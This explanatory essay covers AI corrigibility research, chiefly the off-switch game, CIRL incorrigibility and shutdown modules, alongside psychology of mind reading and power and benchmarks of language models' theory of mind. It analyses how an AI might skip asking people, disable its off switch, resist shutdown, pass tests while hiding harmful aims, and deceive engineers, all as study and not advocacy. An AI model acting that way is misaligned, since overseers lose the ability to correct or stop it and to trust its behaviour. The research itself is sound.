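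In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine whose only goal is to serve a person would let her switch it off. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, but the machine knows only how probable each possible value is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off. The model assigns switching off a value of zero.

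If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger in each case. Without her, the machine has to choose before it knows *U*, and the best it can get is the average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger. Its gain from deferring to her is the difference:

gain from deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

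E means the average over everything the machine thinks possible. The gain can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or zero. The formula has the same form as the one for the value of reading a person, since both measure the value of learning something before choosing. Here, the machine learns what the person wants from whether she stops it.

Suppose a household assistant is thinking of selling a woman's old car. It estimates a 60% chance that the sale would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10, because she might be attached to the car. Selling without asking is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). Asking first is worth 6, because she will stop the sale if she wants to keep the car, so the assistant gains 4 by deferring to her.

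If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, she turns down some good sales and allows some bad ones. Asking is then worth 5, which is still well above 2.

Next, the assistant learns to read her so well that it is certain the sale would be good for her. Selling without asking is worth 10, but asking first is worth 9, because one time in ten she will refuse by mistake. An assistant that cares only about her welfare therefore has a reason not to ask.

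| Assistant's estimate of the chance that the sale is good for her | Value of selling without asking | Value of asking, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

With these stakes, the assistant gains from asking her only while its confidence in the answer is lower than her chance of being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine certain of what a person wants has a reason to bypass her if she ever makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

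The game also assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with another source might disable its off switch, use that source and then decide for itself. Her messages or her face could be such a source, so a machine that reads minds well might not need to wait for her answer even when it is unsure what she wants.

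The assistant would still have a reason to ask if the woman knew something about the world that it didn't, such as that she had promised the car to her sister. But mind reading covers beliefs as well as wishes, and an assistant that could infer the promise would not need to ask about it.

A machine that no longer has a reason to ask a person before acting may still serve her well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that a machine would not need an off switch if it had truly eliminated its uncertainty in the right way. That may be true, but a woman whose assistant sells her car without asking has lost control over what happens to it, even if she is glad of the money. Perfect mind reading would ensure that a machine that aims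 to serve people did so well, but not that they could stop it. People also could not easily check that the machine had read them correctly.

### When the machine misreads people

The off-switch game allows the machine to be unsure what a person wants, but assumes that the truth is among the possibilities it considers and that it interprets her behaviour correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the game.) In Carey's example, a machine can choose a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

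When the risky action would be disastrous, the person orders the machine to shut down. The faulty machine infers from her order which situation it is in, but it rates the risky action above the safe one in both situations, so it carries on. This happens 5% of the time, and her average loss from it is 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

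The same could happen to a machine with a detailed but mistaken theory of someone's mind. If it were sure that a customer wanted a new contract and was only nervous about change, it could take each protest as further evidence of her nervousness, so she could not correct it by telling it what she wanted.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. Hadfield-Menell has accepted much of the criticism. He told Filan about later work with Smitha Milli on a repeated version of the game, in which a person recommends one of ten actions each round and the machine decides whether to obey. Giving the machine irrelevant things to consider did little harm, but when its model left out things that mattered to the person, the machine could be "confidently wrong". He concluded that designers who are unsure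 whether they have included everything important should make the machine simply obey, at least for a long initial period.

Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module that stops the machine whatever the rest of it has concluded, and that is simple enough for programmers to verify. In his example, the module raises the person's average result to 0.9, because she gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one. He thinks such a module is quite feasible within the same framework.

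The shutdown module has to keep working even when the machine could get more reward without it. Carey shows that a faulty machine may avoid situations in which anyone can press the shutdown button. Designers could reward the machine for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, it will shut down when nothing is wrong. They could instead set the reward equal to the expected reward for carrying on, so that the machine has no preference between the two, but then even a slight advantage from avoiding the button would be enough to make the machine avoid it.

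Yudkowsky's research institute and the Berkeley group Hadfield-Menell belonged to also disagree about what the machine should be uncertain of. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference (2022)* explains the dispute with the example of a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such a machine would have a reason to ask people about colours until it had learned their preference, but no reason to ask whether they wanted the paperclips.

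Even if people can't be sure of one machine, they could use others to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI improve both deception and its detection, and suggest having simpler, more reliable systems supervise more capable ones. For example, an engineer's AI assistant might warn her that a message was playing on her fears.

Too many false alarms would make such warnings useless. If one message in 100 were manipulative, and the assistant flagged 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones, only about 15% of its warnings would be right. She would probably learn to ignore them. Warnings would work better for rare and important requests, such as one to loosen the machine's restrictions, where a false alarm causes only a short delay. They would still give little protection if both machines were copies of the same model, because both would probably miss the same things.

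### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Pinker and LeCun argue that people wrongly assume any intelligent being would seek power because humans do. They say humans compete for status and power because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. A machine has no such ancestors, so it could understand people very well without wanting to rule them.

Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not determine goals, as his orthogonality thesis states. He disagrees about whether a machine without ambition would still have a reason to resist control.

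Some have argued that a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert for this view. Against it, they cite the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that staying switched on serves most goals, and their co-author Stuart Russell, who remarked that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For example, if the phone shop's agent expects to win 1,000 more renewals while it runs and none once it is off, and there is a 5% chance that the shop will switch it off before it starts, disabling the switch is worth 50 renewals to it.

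*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents (2025)* makes a similar point with a mathematical model of agents that simply maximise their expected reward. In the model, an agent never earns anything again once it is switched off, but it earns a little even in states that people consider catastrophic. It would therefore rather continue into a catastrophe than shut down.

It may be easier for an agent that reads people well to reassure the person in charge of its off switch than to tamper with the switch. A trained salesman who wants to keep his job can also reassure his manager, but he has to sleep, and his manager can usually tell when he is nervous.

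This reasoning applies to machines that maximise some outcome, and developers may be able to build other kinds. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* describes three ways to weaken the incentive to resist: making a machine indifferent to shutdown, making it behave as though shutdown will never happen, or making it uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends mostly on a machine's motivation to reject rogue actions, whatever they would achieve. An honest employee, for example, does not steal from the till even when she could put the money to better use, so her employer can trust her without sharing her hopes for the world. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that building machines that tend towards perfectly rational pursuit of a goal is "probably a mistake".

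Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations would notice dangerous single-mindedness early. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They also expect machines trained to maximise one score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race.

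That kind of trial exposes a machine that misunderstands what people want. But a machine that understands people very well would also understand what its testers hoped to see, and if its aims were harmful, it could behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem.

To see how much this weakens the trials, suppose half of all new machines have harmful aims and the harmless ones always pass. If the harmful ones read their testers poorly and pass 10% of the time, about 9% of the machines that pass are harmful. If they read their testers well and pass 90% of the time, the share is about 47%. Testers would then need to examine how a machine works inside as well as how it behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor count access to a machine's inner workings among the defenders' advantages,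 but say its value depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in learning to interpret it.

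## Whether reading others well brings power among people

People differ in how well they read one another. If reading people well makes them easier to influence, good mind readers should tend to gain power over poor ones. Psychologists and biologists have looked for signs of this among apes, in offices and in negotiations, although much of their research addresses a slightly different question.

### Machiavellian intelligence

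In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten described how a young baboon they called Paul came across an adult female who had just dug up some food. Paul looked around and screamed. His mother, who outranked the other female, came running and chased her away, and Paul ate the food.

Byrne and Whiten's book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) sets out the hypothesis that primates became intelligent largely through social competition. An animal that lives in a stable group gets food and mates partly by outwitting its companions and forming the right alliances. As some animals improve at this, the rest need to be cleverer to keep up, so intelligence grows over the generations.

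Byrne and Nadia Corp found support for the hypothesis in 2004, using researchers' observations of primates deceiving each other. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceived more often, even after allowing for how much researchers had watched each species. But DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and provides more energy.

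Paul may also have been less cunning than he looked. If screaming near an animal with food had brought his mother before, he could have learned the trick by trial and error, without any idea of what she would believe.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it only weakly supports the argument that people would lose control. It explains why reading others was useful enough to favor a bigger brain, but the gains could be small. Paul got one meal and remained a junior member of his troop. His rivals were also evolving, so no baboon could get far ahead of the others. A machine could improve within a few years while people's ability to read it, or each other, stayed about the same. There is no example in evolution of such a one-sided race. People dominate other apes much more because of tools, language and large-scale cooperation than because they can read apes' minds.

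### Bosses and subordinates

In an office, people with less power have more reason to read the people above them. An employee whose pay depends on her boss's mood gains a lot by noticing it, while the boss can often ignore hers at little risk.

In experiments published in 1985 and 1992, the psychologist Sara Snodgrass put people in pairs and randomly made one the boss and the other the subordinate. After working together, each person used statements such as "I was the dominant one" to rate themselves, their partner and how they thought their partner saw them. Subordinates were better at guessing how their bosses saw them, but bosses were better at guessing how their subordinates saw themselves.

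Bosses may have done well because of general knowledge about the roles, since anyone could guess that a subordinate did not feel dominant without knowing anything about her. A reanalysis of 20 pairs from a repeat of the experiment removed this knowledge and kept only what people knew about their own partner. Subordinates were then more accurate than bosses on both questions, though neither group was good. The average correlation between guesses and true answers was about 0.26 for subordinates and 0.13 for bosses, where 1 would be a perfect match.

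Subordinates might have done better because bosses are easier to read. Hall, Latu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonverbal Communication and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations*, note that accuracy in a live conversation depends on both the reader's skill and how clearly the other person expresses herself. They describe an experiment in which members of a college sorority and applicants to it described shapes to each other. The members understood the applicants better than the applicants understood them. But outsiders who listened to the recordings found the members' descriptions less clear, so the applicants did worse because their task was harder. According to Hall and colleagues, only three studies have fully separated the two explanations, and in these the partner's clarity accounted for the reader's accuracy.

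This matters for machines too. An engineer who confides in an AI assistant all day makes herself easy to read.

Power might also make people worse at reading others. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), the psychologist Adam Galinsky and three colleagues asked participants to draw the letter E on their foreheads. Those they had made to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

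Another of their experiments was close to a false-belief test. They asked 42 students to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. The students then read about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emails the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend could not know. The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. Those who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, against 4.84 for the others, apparently because they forgot that the friend did not know what they knew. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.12 to 1.41.

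The effect almost vanished in a much larger study. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole and colleagues (2016) asked the original researchers for advice on the procedure, then repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people. The averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.10. Only about one in 20 of the separate samples showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

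The forehead experiment has not held up well either. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated it in person and adapted it for people online. An American online sample leaned in the expected direction, but the other samples did not. The combined odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), so the data are consistent with an effect in either direction or none.

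Lammers and colleagues suggest that some replications fail because people differ in how easily they can recall an experience of power, and those who find it hard do not feel powerful as a result. Ebersole and colleagues found no larger effect among people who wrote more about their memory, though length is only a rough guide to how easily it came to mind. Writing about power for a few minutes probably does little to people's theory of mind. Years of real power might do more, for example because a president's staff are afraid to contradict him, but a writing exercise cannot test that.

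### What ninety studies found

Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu combined the results of more than 90 studies of rank and accuracy in a meta-analysis. As Hall and colleagues summarise it, neither high-ranking nor low-ranking people have a clear overall advantage. The results varied a great deal with how researchers defined rank and what they asked people to judge:

| Kind of rank | What researchers measured | Who did better |
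|---|---|---|
| Higher income, education or social class | Judging feelings from recorded faces, voices and bodies | Higher-ranking people |
| Power assigned in an experiment | Remembering what someone else said or wrote | People given more power |
| Dominant personality | Judging others in standard tests | Responsible, empathic types did better and aggressive, selfish types did worse |
| Rank in a live conversation | Judging the partner's feelings or opinions | Lower-ranking people, but possibly because their partners were easier to read |

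Powerful people's motives also seem to affect how well they read others. In an experiment by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, people in a powerful role with an empathic outlook read emotions better than those with a selfish one. The researchers also included people with neither high nor low rank, which few others have done. This group read emotions about as well as low-ranking people, which suggests that power had made the high-ranking people more accurate.

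A good manager may read her staff well because she feels responsible for them, while a selfish one may not bother. There is little reason to expect selfish machines to be worse at reading people too, because developers can train a machine to do this well whatever its aims are.

### Whether skill comes before power

These studies mostly tested whether power affects how well people read others, but the argument for loss of control depends on the reverse, that reading others well brings power. An experiment that assigns the role of boss at random cannot test this, because nobody earned the role by reading people well. Comparing managers with their staff cannot settle it either, since managers who read people better may have been promoted because of that skill or may have acquired it by managing.

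Hall and colleagues note that organisational researchers generally assume that reading others well helps people become leaders. In a supporting study from 2012, Walter and colleagues found that business students who were better at judging feelings were more likely to emerge as leaders of their work groups. But leading a student project brings only modest power, and students who read others well may also be more sociable or more intelligent, which could explain the result.

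Negotiation provides a more direct test, because researchers can change how people approach it and then measure what each person gets. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues distinguished perspective taking (considering the world from another person's viewpoint) from empathy (connecting with that person emotionally). In one exercise, participants negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could not pay as much as the seller needed, but they could still agree if the buyer also offered the seller a job.

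Across three studies, perspective taking helped people find such hidden agreements and win more for themselves. Empathy helped less, and sometimes made people less likely to find a deal or reduced their profit. Someone who feels the other side's disappointment may concede too early.

This is some of the best evidence that thinking about other minds brings influence, and it applies fairly well to machines, which could work out what people want without feeling anything for them. But people who consider the other side's perspective may do better just because they ask better questions, without reading anyone more accurately. Part of their gain also came from deals that benefited both sides, and the seller who was paid and also got a job lost no control in the deal.

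### Manipulative people

*Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz, 2010) found that more manipulative people were no better at reading others and, if anything, were worse. It compared participants' theory of mind with their scores for "Machiavellianism", a personality trait that psychologists measure with questions such as whether it is wise to flatter important people. If manipulation depended on reading people well, the more Machiavellian participants should have done better on theory of mind.

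Miao, Humphrey and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 when they pooled studies of emotional intelligence. People with higher scores for Machiavellianism tended to have lower emotional intelligence. Emotional intelligence is broader than theory of mind, since it includes managing one's own feelings, but it also covers recognising what others feel.

So people willing to manipulate others are not usually gifted mind readers. They may succeed by being ready to lie when others would not, or by trying many people until one gives in. The tests are weaker evidence about the ablest manipulators, because a successful swindler is unlikely to volunteer for a study, and a very cunning person might not admit to flattery in a questionnaire. The combination of harmful aims and excellent mind reading is unusual in people, but developers could accidentally build a machine that has both.

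### The infant and the parent

Geoffrey Hinton expects machines to surpass people at emotional manipulation, but he finds some hope in how babies control their mothers. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called this the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it was much more capable than they are.

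The person who is much better at reading the other's mind does not necessarily have the advantage. A mother knows far more about what her baby wants than the baby knows about her, yet she still gets up at three in the morning when the baby cries. Understanding the cry better helps her take better care of the baby.

But the baby's influence comes from the mother's biology. Over millions of years, parents who ignored their infants left fewer descendants, so evolution favoured parents who found crying hard to ignore. The mother also has a direct genetic interest in the baby's survival. Machines have no such history with people, so developers would have to create the attachment through training and then check that it would last as the machine became more capable.

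Even a devoted mother is not under her baby's control in the way a machine must be if people are to switch it off. The baby can get her attention, but it cannot dismiss her or overrule her decision to wean it. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that natural selection leads parents and offspring to disagree about matters like weaning, because a parent often does better by saving some of her effort for other children. When they disagree, the parent usually decides. A few parents neglect or kill their infants, and other adults have to step in. People who relied on a maternal machine might be safe and well cared for, but they would depend on it continuing to care for them. Hinton's comparison is therefore better evidence that people could live well under a more capable machine than that they could keep control of it.

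### The limits of comparing people

People differ much less from one another in how well they read minds than the argument supposes machines would differ from people. This can make mind reading look unimportant for gaining power, even if reading minds much better than people do would give a machine a great deal of it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's skill at reading others has a standard deviation of one unit, that each extra unit raises the share of people someone can persuade by two percentage points, and that charm, rank and luck, which are unrelated to reading skill, together make that share vary with a standard deviation of ten points. The correlation between reading skill and persuasion would be only about 0.2, and a psychologist might reasonably conclude that reading people well is a minor advantage. But if the relationship stayed the same that far out, a machine ten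 units better than the average person could persuade a share of people 20 percentage points larger than it could with average skill.

The benefit of each extra unit of reading skill might not stay the same. Once the phone shop knows exactly what each customer cares about, for example, reading customers even better cannot improve its choice of appeal. If the benefit levelled off after two units, the machine would gain four points instead of 20. It would be hard to distinguish these possibilities by studying people, since very few would be more than two units above average.

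People who read others well are also limited by time. Someone who had 20 conversations a day, every day, would need about 137 years to talk to a million people. A television preacher can reach a million at once, but he has to say the same thing to all of them, and a courtier who has studied one king for years knows how to flatter only that king. A company can run many copies of a language model at once, and unlike any human manipulator so far, the copies can each hold a separate conversation while using what the others have learned about which messages work.

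## Tests of how well machines read people

The argument that people would lose control of machines starts with a forecast that machines will read people far better than people read each other, and that this will let them predict what people do. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with short stories about invented characters, which are easy to write and mark. Far fewer tests involve living people.

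### The cat in the basket

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reprints one of the stories Kosinski used in his first tests. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home and doesn't know what has happened. Where will he look for the cat?

As with the letter that the butler moved, a reader has to separate where the cat is from where John last saw it, and check whether he has learned anything since. John was out and nobody told him the cat had moved, so he will look in the basket. Kosinski gave the models an unfinished sentence, "John thinks that the cat is in the", and recorded the probability they gave each possible next word. GPT-3.5, his best model at the time, gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

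A model could reach the same answer without any idea of what John believes, by always naming the first container in the story. To guard against this in his published study, Kosinski used 40 new tasks written by research assistants who did not know the hypothesis. Each task had versions in which the character knows the truth, as John would if he had watched Mark move the cat, and versions in which the two containers swap places. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model correctly answered all 16 questions about its eight versions. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which he compared to a six-year-old's performance. That score is better than it may seem, because a model that answered 98% of the questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks.

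In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA2 and 1,907 people. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes the tests, which range from false beliefs to indirect requests, irony and faux pas. In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without realising it, for example by mocking curtains that her friend has just bought. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of the tests but did worse on faux pas, which was the only test on which LLaMA2 beat people. Both faux pas results were misleading, LLaMA2's because it tended to answer that the speaker had not known the fact that made the remark hurtful, whether or not that was true. GPT-4 had avoided committing to an answer, and it did well when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely.

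Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested language models on longer chains of mental states, such as "Ann knows that Ben believes that Carla hopes that Dev thinks that Ella wants Finn to suspect something". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on chains of six, like this one. But people lose track of such sentences mainly because they can't hold that much in memory, and they seldom need such long chains to understand anyone.

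Newer models do almost perfectly on the classic stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. On the two sets of false-belief stories, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake. GPT-5 made a single partial mistake across all the older tests.

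Such scores cannot show that a machine is much better than people, because most adults also find the stories easy. If a person and a machine both get full marks, the test cannot measure any further difference between them.

### Small changes to the stories

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the best-known false-belief stories are all over the internet with their answers, so they are probably in the models' training text. A model may then recognise the story instead of working out what the character believes.

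Ullman tested this by making small changes that reverse the right answer. In one, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 still gave a 97% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. In another, both men come home and the question is where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thinks it is in the basket.

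De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories using most of the same changes, since newer models may have seen Ullman's stories. They gave points for both the answer and the reasoning. The table shows how confident GPT-3.5 was in the wrong answer to Ullman's versions and how the four reasoning models scored on the new ones. Each average is based on only eight answers.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer (Ullman) | Average score of four reasoning models (de Haan and colleagues) |
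|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| The person who finds the bag cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told her what is in it | 97% | 94% |
| She filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 88% |
| Someone tells the absent person about the move | 97% | 100% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| The object is *on* the containers, not *in* them | 97% | 0% |

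Reasoning seems to have helped. Claude scored 10 out of 14 on the changed stories with reasoning on and 7 with it off. But all the models failed when the object was in plain view. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he could see the flower as soon as he came in.

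De Haan and colleagues think that the models failed because they cannot picture the room. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, reached a similar conclusion by changing a story one detail at a time. Earlier models often missed that someone who sees a transparent container also sees what is in it. On this view, they had trouble working out what people can see rather than what people believe. Claude's remark suggests that familiarity also played a part. The stories are also slightly ambiguous, since Adu might walk towards the chest out of habit. Without scores from people, it is hard to say how many would give the "wrong" answer.

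Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 easy sums right but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. His argument is a good one against crediting a machine that fails in this way with a theory of mind. Such failures matter less for the phone shop's agent, which could sell plenty of contracts while misreading one customer in ten, than for a machine with a single chance to persuade a wary engineer.

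### Whether there is a theory behind the answers

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind has to be one consistent account of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone who has one should give consistent answers to matching problems. They looked for this consistency, which no single story can reveal.

They therefore wrote two sets of problems with the same logic. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. If Jason likes only apples and believes the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, he should walk to the basket. In the other, he is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. If he likes only action films and believes the early one is a romance, he should wait. The researchers used all 243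 combinations of what Jason likes, what he believes and what is really there.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did well on the fruit set and the film set taken separately. Its predictions were closest to those of a simple formula that weighs beliefs, desires and effort as a sensible person would. But its predictions about the fruit were a poor guide to its predictions about the films, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer what Jason believed from what he did, but only 0.18 when it had to infer what he liked.

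GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each set. The researchers asked it to infer the beliefs or wishes that explained Jason's action, then gave it those beliefs or wishes and asked what he would do. It did not reliably predict the action it had just explained.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers tested only one model, in November 2024. They also assumed that a mind with a real theory would score close to 1, but did not check this by giving people the same problems. People might not be perfectly consistent either, because waiting 85 minutes for a film and walking 50 steps for an apple are different kinds of effort.

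GPT-4o did much better in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026), which compared five models with people on Strange Stories, a test about why characters say and do things. The researchers varied how many useful clues each text contained and added distracting details. Earlier and smaller models did worse when clues were scarce, but GPT-4o was about as accurate as people even in the hardest conditions.

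Both findings about GPT-4o can be true, just as a student who has seen thousands of physics problems may answer most new ones correctly without being able to connect them to one another.

### Who knows what

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice items of 46 kinds, in Chinese and English. The best models of late 2025 got more than 80% right. Most models did very well on emotions and desires, but the median score on items about what another person can see was about 20%, though the people who checked these items agreed on every answer. Each item had four options, so guessing would have earned 25%. Models that score lower than that probably tend to choose a particular wrong answer, such as one that describes the scene from their own viewpoint.

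GPT-5.1 scored 96% on stories about people who hide their feelings, a task children master late, but only 62% on the much easier task of connecting what someone has seen with what they know. But Tong and colleagues made the models answer immediately with a letter, so the scores probably understate what reasoning models can do.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list everything each character in a story believes, instead of answering one question at the end. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also list among Bob's beliefs that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob could not think that, because he did not see her move it.

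The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 62 out of 100 at listing beliefs. This score means little by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the reference answers, had scored only 73 against lists that people made, and marking the answers with a different program raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Models found it easier to list the facts of a story than to say which character knew them. When labeling beliefs as private, shared or public, even the best model was right only about 75% of the time. Answering questions and tracking beliefs were also fairly separate skills. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last at answering questions about the same stories.

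Models' weakness at tracking who knows what matters to the argument for loss of control. A machine that deceives a company has to remember what it told each engineer, who has read which log and who has talked to whom, while a chatbot that flatters one user has to follow only one person's thinking. One slip could expose the deception. At the end of 2025, models were worse at this kind of tracking than at judging emotions. It may be one of the easier weaknesses to fix, since an agent could keep written notes.

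### Predicting an opponent

Tests that ask questions about a story don't require the test-taker to act on the answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and several models play games that they won by predicting an opponent. In the first game, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned about a third less, mostly because it shirked nearly every time, but it did as well as people when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

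The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three opponents. The simplest did not anticipate the player's moves, and the most advanced anticipated how the player would anticipate its own. GPT-5 scored 1.58 standard deviations higher than people, a very large difference. It did better against more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse.

This is the clearest lead for a machine in any of these tests, but all the opponents were computer programs. The human players believed they were playing another person, and they had three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 had no time limit. A computer should also be good at predicting a program that follows fixed rules. It is not known whether GPT-5 would have the same lead against people, who get bored and change their minds. Predicting an opponent is also easier than changing their mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory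 of Mind?* (Moore and colleagues, 2025) tests that harder skill with a multi-step persuasion game.

### What a particular person was thinking

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave GPT-4o two versions of a test in which people see a photograph of only the area around someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes that person's state of mind. GPT-4o did better than people when the faces were upright and worse when they were upside down. Its errors were consistent, and with upright faces they were the same kind that people make, but with inverted faces they were different. This difference suggests that GPT-4o reaches its answers in another way and could fail where people would not expect it to.

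The correct answers on the eyes test are also only what judges agreed the eyes expressed. The stories have the same limitation, since their writers decide what the characters think. A machine can do well by learning how people usually interpret others, even where people are usually wrong.

The psychologist William Ickes devised a test of what he calls empathic accuracy, or how well one person can guess another's thoughts and feelings. He filmed two people talking, then asked each of them to watch the film, stop it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and write it down. The other person watched the same film and guessed what had been written at each stop. Raters then judged how close the guesses were. Strangers typically score about 20% of the maximum and close friends or spouses about 35%, so a machine has plenty of room to do better.

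There is little evidence on how well language models would do. In 2024 Ala Tak and Jonathan Gratch tested GPT-4 on people's descriptions of emotional events in their own lives. Its answers were closer to other readers' guesses about what the writers had felt than to the writers' own accounts. This is to be expected of a system that learned from human writing, and it suggests that training on more text of the same kind might make a model excellent at matching the average reader's guesses, but not better than people at reading others. To surpass people, a model would probably have to learn from people's own reports or their later behavior.

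Lie detection gives some idea of how far machines can outperform people at reading people. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people correctly distinguish lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In 2024 Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements about people's weekend plans. It judged about 67% of new statements correctly, while people did no better than chance. Both judged the statements from the same information, but only the model had seen many labelled examples beforehand. In 2023 Riccardo Loconte and colleagues had found that a model trained on two kinds of lie did little better than guessing on a third.

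### Traits from posts and Likes

People's posts often reveal facts they never meant to share. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each user's age, sex, income, home town and other details. One user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that this person was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns, turning right from the left-hand lane to keep clear of the trams.

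GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. People had worked out the correct answers by reading the same profiles and searching the web, so the study could not have shown that GPT-4 was more accurate than people. It showed that GPT-4 could do the work about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. For a company with millions of users, the speed and lower cost are more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

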